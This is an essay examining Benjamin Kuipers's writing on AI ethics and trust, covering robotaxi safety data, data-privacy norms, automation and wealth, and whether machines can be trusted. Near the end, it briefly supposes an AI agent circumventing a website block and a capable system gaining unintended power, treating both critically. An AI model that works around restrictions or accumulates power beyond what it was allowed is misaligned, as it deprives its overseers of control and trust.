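Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven enough miles without a driver for a statistical comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's reported crashes with human benchmarks for the same kinds of vehicle, road and location. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction for pedestrians at 92%. The cars were not significantly worse than the human benchmarks in any of the eleven crash types.

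An independent comparison followed in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than people did in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

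According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers. The overall reduction in crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

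SN-2 sets a higher standard than either comparison because it refers to a skilled and alert driver, while the human drivers in the data include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's reductions are so large that it may well meet that standard in many situations, but to show this, researchers would have to compare its cars with good drivers facing the same hazards.

The results also provide little evidence about other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. That method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

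Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen object to judging cars by net risk alone. A fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting some of the risk to pedestrians or other vulnerable people. It could also have a good average safety record but still drive in ways that would be negligent for a human. Koopman and Widen want regulators to examine these problems separately, and not excuse them because overall risk is low. Kuipers assigns their paper in his 2026 course, where Koopman is a guest lecturer.

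The results by crash type partly address their worry about Waymo, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists also fell. But single failures still matter. Teoh and colleagues note that a driverless car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and that this helped end Cruise's programme. They also cite a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In that crash, SN-2 concerns whether a good driver could have avoided the child at that moment, and SN-3 concerns whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

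Kuipers's norms also cover situations that don't show up in crash totals. He thinks a car should monitor its own ability to drive, and stop safely and ask for help when it can't handle the conditions. It should also be able to show a pedestrian at a crossing that it has seen them and will wait.

### What internet users think they have agreed to

The next norms are about companies such as Google and Facebook, which offer free services and earn money from advertisers. Kuipers thinks this can be a fair exchange. He states four norms that users would like to trust these companies to follow, and argues that the companies violate all of them.

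| Norm | What users would like to trust | Kuipers's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| SN-4 | Companies build profiles from information I knowingly provide, and advertisers use them to show me relevant ads | Companies collect far more than users knowingly provide |
| SN-5 | Apart from marked ads, search results are the best attempt to find what I want | Companies design results to influence behaviour beyond shopping |
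| SN-6 | Apart from marked ads, my feed is a fairly unbiased sample of my contacts' posts, and they see mine on the same basis | Companies use feeds to influence behaviour too |
| SN-7 | Nobody will combine small facts I share in different places into an invasive profile | Combining such facts is how companies build profiles |

Kuipers once searched for a style of dining-room chair in one browser and soon saw Facebook advertisements for it in another. He found this creepy, though the information was harmless. Other accurate inferences can do damage, for example by revealing someone's political opinions to a repressive government.

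Kuipers doubts that users' consent means much, though companies can cite it. He points to a study of the Nest smart thermostat, whose British customers had to read at least 13 legal documents to understand their rights. With connected devices and apps included, a single product could involve a thousand contracts.

Kuipers's evidence is stronger for SN-4 and SN-7 than for the other two. He relies largely on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* for the claim that companies manipulate search results and feeds. SN-6 is also hard to apply, because a feed has to put some posts first and he doesn't say what an unbiased order would be.

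Wrong inferences can be worse than accurate ones. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to check unemployment insurance claims. If the details from a worker and an employer did not match, MiDAS treated the difference as evidence of fraud by the worker. It sent a letter to the worker's last known address and, if no reply came within ten days, imposed large financial penalties without human review. A later review of 22,427 fraud charges from 2013 to 2015 found that 93% of them, nearly 21,000, were wrong.

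The designers of MiDAS made a grossly wrong assumption, but a system can also pick up errors from data. Kuipers gives the example of heart attacks, whose symptoms often differ between women and men. Doctors had studied mostly male patients, so they often misdiagnosed women.

None of the norms from SN-4 to SN-7 would have stopped MiDAS, since they concern privacy and manipulation, not accuracy. SN-8 is broader and would give any organisation that systematically collects and analyses personal data a fiduciary duty to use it in the best interest of the person it describes. A fiduciary, such as a pension fund's manager, must avoid conflicts of interest and act only for the beneficiary. Kuipers would still let companies profit from personalised advertising as long as they did not exploit users. Companies could not rely on consent forms designed to go unread, and they would be responsible for how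 their partners protected the data.

Even SN-8 fits MiDAS awkwardly, because an unemployment agency cannot act only in the claimant's interest. It owes claimants accuracy and a fair hearing, but it also has to protect public money from fraud.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more general objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and companies such as Facebook earn more when they track people closely and keep them online. A duty to users would therefore conflict with how these companies make money. Khan and Pozen also feared it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size and power. A law could put users first, because directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits. But it would have to restrict the most profitable uses of data, and Kuipers leaves those details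 to legislatures and courts.

Legislators have adopted the idea only in part. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 calls organisations that decide how to process personal data "data fiduciaries", but does not give them a general duty to act in users' best interest. The European Union came closer in its Data Governance Act of 2022, which imposed a best-interest duty on certain services that help people share their data, but not on the main businesses of companies such as Google and Facebook. In the United States, Senator Brian Schatz introduced four versions of the Data Care Act between 2018 and 2023. They included a duty of loyalty to users, but Congress did not pass any of them.

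### Fair shares and new jobs

Kuipers introduces the subject of wealth with the Ultimatum Game. One player receives $100 and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would settle on an offer of about $1, since $1 is better than nothing. In experiments, people usually offer $40 to $50. They tend to reject offers below about $30 because they are willing to lose money to punish someone who treats them unfairly.

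Kuipers thinks whole societies can react the same way. Under SN-9, people who help a joint effort succeed will get a share of what it produces. He argues that Americans could trust this for several decades after the Second World War, when typical pay rose about as fast as productivity. In his chart, typical pay levels off in the mid-1970s while productivity keeps rising. He links this to the economist Milton Friedman's argument that companies are responsible only to their shareholders. People who feel cheated may become angry enough to damage their society and themselves, like Samson pulling down the temple in the Bible.

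The game also shows a weakness in SN-9. A player who accepts $1 has shared in the benefits, so the norm as written allows an offer that most people would reject. The norm needs a standard for how large a share is fair.

In *Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?* (2017), the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers challenged a common reading of the gap between pay and productivity. They accepted that typical pay had fallen behind productivity, but found that it still tended to grow faster when productivity grew faster. This suggests that workers continued to benefit from productivity growth while other forces held their pay down. If so, the gap alone does not show that companies stopped sharing the gains. Kuipers can still call the overall result unfair, but he needs more evidence to blame it on a change in business ethics.

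He also worries that AI will take over jobs and add to the anger. He expects automation to keep making society richer, and his proposal starts from there. He adds that people need meaningful work as well as an income, and that there is plenty of useful work no company can do at a profit. Childcare is his clearest example. Good care needs well-qualified staff and few children per carer, the staff deserve a living wage, and many families cannot afford the resulting price. An employer who wants a profit has to give up quality, decent pay or affordability.

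Kuipers would use some of the wealth from automation to subsidise such jobs, including teaching, care for the elderly, environmental work and raising one's own children. He thinks a committed local person would look after a neighbourhood park at least as well as a machine might, and would gain meaningful work. He hopes a market could distribute the subsidies and reward people who create useful jobs. He does not explain how that market would measure a job's value to society, which is difficult because profit is no longer the measure. He admits the hardest part would be political, since someone has to move the money from the owners of automated businesses to the people doing the new jobs.

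## How the chapter has been used, criticised and revised

Published discussion of Kuipers's chapter appears scarce. Kuipers cites it once in *Trust and Cooperation*, in a sentence about his own earlier work. He does not cite it in *AI and Society*, where he cites the 2022 paper for the theory instead.

The philosopher Fabio Tollon reviewed the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in the journal *Prometheus*. In a passage quoted on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for the handbook (2021), he credits the editors with a book that will stay relevant in a field where most writing dates quickly. He is praising the whole volume rather than any one chapter.

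The handbook also has an online companion with further reading for each chapter. C4E Journal's *Chapter 22. Perspectives on Ethics of AI* describes 36 works, including nine from Kuipers's own bibliography and some as recent as 2022. The page doesn't discuss his argument, but a few of the works are relevant to it. Vanderelst and Winfield argued in 2018 that someone could easily corrupt the mechanism that makes a robot behave ethically, and they urged caution about putting it in robots whose failures could hurt people. Kuipers's design has this weakness, since anyone who could relabel the stored cases could make a robot behave badly.

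Kuipers himself has made the fullest use of the chapter, in his teaching. He assigns it twice in his winter 2026 course at Michigan. Students read it with the Moral Machine study for a class on car dilemmas, then return to the part on wealth for a class on economic inequality, for which he tells them to follow the footnotes. For the general theory they read *Trust and Cooperation*, so he now seems to use the chapter mainly for its examples. His newest paper on the reading list is *AI and Society* (*Communications of the ACM*, August 2023).

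The most useful criticism comes from writers who dispute positions that Kuipers shares, though they were not replying to his chapter.

### Morality beyond cooperation

Kuipers's definition of ethics in the chapter mentions only positive-sum and negative-sum interactions, which suggests that ethics has no other purpose. The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the name "Cooperation Dogma" for the view that morality only serves to get people to work together. In *Our Moral Fate* (2020), he argues that some moralities do more than this, though he accepts that morality began as an aid to cooperation and that people still need it for that purpose.

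The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry defends the stronger claim. As Kuipers explains, Curry and his colleagues list seven problems of cooperation and match each to a type of morality. For example, allocating resources to relatives gives rise to family values, and dividing things up gives rise to fairness. They then checked anthropologists' records of 60 societies and almost always found mentions of the behaviour that the theory predicted, always in positive terms.

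This is good evidence that people in very different societies value cooperation, but it cannot show that they value only cooperation. Curry's critics point to moral rules that seem to have little to do with cooperation, such as those about sex, dead bodies and, in India, cattle.

Kuipers sides with Buchanan. In 2022 he defines ethics as knowledge of how to act and what sort of person to be, and makes a separate claim that this knowledge supports cooperation, "among other things". He also argues that trust explains some duties that seem to bring no benefit to the people who carry them out. People who care for disabled members of their community may get nothing back from them. But a hunter who knows that the group would look after him if he were injured is more willing to join a dangerous hunt.

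That explanation is more convincing for care that people might one day need themselves than for duties to animals. Suppose a warehouse robot finds a stray cat. A rule against hurting it might reassure the staff, but most people would say the reason for the rule is the cat's pain. Engineers could still store the right verdict in Kuipers's case format by labelling cruelty to cats "bad". But if the robot had only cooperation to generalise from, it might learn to be gentle only when people could see it. Kuipers's 2022 wording is compatible with basing the rule on the cat's pain, but does not give that better reason itself.

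### People outside the society

Kuipers is also more open in 2022 about the harm that trust within a group can do. Customs in clothing, speech and table manners show who belongs to a society, and people tend to presume that fellow members are more trustworthy. This makes it easier for members to cooperate, but Kuipers acknowledges that it encourages discrimination and racism against outsiders. A security robot that learned from such judgments could treat a foreign accent as a warning sign.

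The evolutionary argument also implies that the loyalty that benefits a tribe's members can endanger its neighbours. Kuipers quotes Charles Darwin's suggestion that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would conquer its rivals.

In *AI and Society*, Kuipers concedes that a cooperative society may still treat outsiders badly, adding only that ethics changes over time through cultural evolution. This concession raises a problem for the chapter, where he judges ethical principles by whether they help a society survive and thrive.

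Suppose a society raids its neighbours, gaining goods worth 60 and doing damage worth 100 (the figures are invented). The two sides together lose 40, so the raid is the kind of negative-sum interaction that ethics is supposed to discourage. But the raiders' society is 60 better off, so the raid passes if the final test is whether that society thrives.

Kuipers could reply that raiding is short-sighted. *Trust and Cooperation* describes hunters who give surplus meat to hungry neighbours in return for a promise to share later, when the hunters' luck may have changed. Raiders lose that insurance, which is often a good reason not to raid, but it would not restrain a society so strong that it never needed its neighbours' help. The reply also objects to raiding because it harms the raiders' own interests, when the more serious objection is that it wrongs the victims.

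A better reply is to count the neighbours as members of a larger society. Kuipers notes that people belong to many overlapping societies, including families, professions and nations, and must decide which principles to follow when these conflict. He gives no rule for deciding. A standard of thriving can guide a society once someone has settled who belongs to it, but it does not require the raiders to include their victims.

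One possible answer is in a book the chapter lists in its bibliography, Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*. According to C4E Journal's summary, Singer argues that altruism began as a drive to protect relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning has since led people to care about a wider circle. On this view, outsiders count because there is no good reason to exclude them, whether or not including them strengthens anyone's society. Kuipers needs some principle of this kind to condemn the successful raiders.

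### Partners or climbing ropes

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Carli and Najjar (2021) set out the reasoning in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*. On this view, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. The person must know what you expect, be free to let you down and deserve blame for doing so. A robot meets none of these conditions, so people who expect it to work because it has worked before are only relying on it.

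Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a common view that people rely on the technology and trust the company that supplies it. They also warn against treating an AI system as a moral agent, because its developers could then avoid responsibility by blaming the system.

The definition of trust that Kuipers adopts seems to apply to machines, because it requires positive expectations of another's intentions "or behavior", and a machine can behave well without having intentions. In 2023, however, Kuipers says the definition presupposes a decision-maker who could exploit the person trusting it. He also acknowledges that "trust" has "a subtly different meaning" for a climbing rope. He compares the AI of the time to such a rope because it made decisions using fairly simple models, whereas people routinely compare several models of the same situation. This brings him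 close to the philosophers who would call trust in such systems reliance.

The rope comparison is harder to reconcile with *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, where Kuipers wants robots, as members of society, to show that they "can trust and be trustworthy". In 2023 he still describes AI systems as acting like members of society, in the same section as the rope. The two statements are compatible if a member only has to make decisions that affect others. But a rope cannot exploit anyone, so the comparison leaves out a danger he had described a year earlier. A program that maximises its own payoff and gives no weight to trust will exploit a partner whenever that increases its payoff, even without ill will.

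The comparison with a climbing rope fits today's AI agents even less well, since they can carry out long tasks on their own. A climber needs to know whether the rope will hold, but someone who asks an agent to collect records from a website also needs to know whether it will stop or look for a workaround if the site blocks it.

Kuipers expected people to judge more sophisticated agents as they judge one another, and he lists ability, benevolence and integrity among the factors in that judgment. An agent that finds a clever way around a restriction may show ability but lack integrity, and a test of ability alone, like a strength test on a rope, would not reveal the problem.

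Judging the agent this way need not excuse its developer, because Kuipers counts corporations as agents with their own duties. In the chapter, he refuses to excuse Google and Facebook for selling tools and data access that let others manipulate voters. His example is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data in the 2016 American election to find people vulnerable to conspiracy theories. By the same reasoning, an AI company would be responsible for what its agents do, which largely answers Duenser and Douglas's worry.

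People may still trust machines too much. Kuipers points out in the chapter that human abilities usually go together, so people assume that a robot with some human-like skills has the rest. Carli and Najjar argue that this tendency is too deep to remove, so telling people not to trust robots does little good. They note that users find robots more competent and trustworthy when the robots talk to themselves while solving problems. Designers can thus increase trust without making a robot safer to trust. Carli and Najjar recommend improving the robot's measurable qualities and asking how little trust people need to use it well.

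Explanations may not solve the problem either. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in AI, and 108 of them linked trust to transparency and explainability. Many of the papers assumed that explanations build trust, but the evidence was mixed. Transparency can also make trust less necessary, since a user who can see what a system is doing has less reason to feel vulnerable.

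People and machines also have to trust each other if machines are to be full partners. C4E Journal lists a 2022 study by Giroux and colleagues, who found that shoppers were less likely to report a mistake to an AI or self-service checkout than to a human cashier, mainly because they felt less guilt. People could therefore be less honest with a machine even if it followed every norm. Kuipers's chapter is almost entirely about what people should be able to expect from machines, with little about how honestly people treat them.

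### How bad models can wear away trust

The largest addition in *Trust and Cooperation* is an argument about decision models. Nobody can reason about the whole world at once, so people and machines use simplified models of it. Kuipers does not object to this. An astronomer predicting an eclipse can treat the Sun, Earth and Moon as points to work out their orbits, then as solid bodies to see where the shadows fall. Each model leaves out something that does not matter for that step.

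A model becomes dangerous when it leaves out something that matters. Kuipers describes a health insurer that used the cost of treatment to measure how ill patients were. Minority patients had received cheaper treatment than other patients who were just as ill, so the model rated them as less ill. He thinks the worst models are usually right, because people learn to depend on them before meeting a situation in which the models fail.

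Kuipers applies the same diagnosis to the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose usual payoffs leave out trustworthiness, and to the Moral Machine, whose scenarios start too late for the car to slow down. A model that leaves out trust can also do lasting damage by leading someone to exploit a partner, who then stops trusting them and may never start again. Others hear about it and offer the exploiter fewer chances to cooperate. If enough people and companies follow such models, suspicion spreads to honest partners too. Kuipers compares this loss of trust to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own interest use up a resource they all need.

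Kuipers proposes adding the missing factor to the model, but the people who built it may not suspect that anything is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied AI systems with incomplete information about what their users want, and showed mathematically that it helps to let the user and the system keep interacting. This gives people a chance to correct an omission that nobody noticed at the start.

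Kuipers sees the same fault in oversimplified capitalism. Adam Smith argued that self-interested traders could serve the public, but Kuipers notes that this requires many competing buyers and sellers, none large enough to dominate. A monopolist can overcharge without losing much business, and a town's only big employer can underpay without losing many workers. Milton Friedman nevertheless told companies to pursue only profit, which Kuipers compares to counting only years in jail. He thinks this attitude spread from business to the wider culture, and cites Ronald Reagan's joke that the most terrifying words in English are an offer of help from the government.

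The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. A joke and an influential essay show that some people encouraged distrust, but they don't show how far trust fell or why. People may also distrust a company or a government because it has treated them badly. In that case their lower trust is accurate, and restoring their trust would be a mistake.

Kuipers deals with this better in 2023, when he treats too much trust and too little as separate dangers. People who trust the collectors of personal data too readily can be exploited, but if people trust no one with it, a government may be unable to use data it badly needs in a public health emergency. Kuipers therefore wants government agencies to give very strong evidence that they can be trusted, and he cites existing laws on health, education and tax records as partial successes. He also doubts that society should permit data brokers, the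 companies that trade in personal profiles, unless it can judge their conduct and respond to abuses. This is stricter than the chapter, where he would let companies profit from personal data as long as they used it in people's best interest.

The 2022 paper ends by discussing threats to society's survival. Kuipers argues that a society that has lost trust cooperates less and has fewer resources, so a crisis it could once have handled may destroy it. He supports this with histories of collapsed societies, though he acknowledges in a note that scholars disagree about how sudden such collapses were. He worries less about superintelligent AI than about people giving control of something like nuclear weapons to a system less intelligent than humans. But a very capable system might also acquire power that nobody meant to give it, so the two dangers are not as separate as he suggests.

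Kuipers's main example is climate change. He thinks the world has already passed the upstream decision point at which it could have prevented the problem, and that limiting the damage will require countries to make sacrifices before they know whether others will do the same. He expects some countries to take advantage of others' sacrifices, and does not claim to know whether there will be enough trust to succeed.

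Kuipers accepts in his own account of cooperation that a credible threat of punishment can replace trust, which suggests that trust is not the only way forward. Countries could agree to impose tariffs on any country that broke its promises, which would give even a distrustful government a reason to comply. They would still need enough trust to make the agreement and to believe that the others would impose the tariffs even when doing so hurt their own trade.
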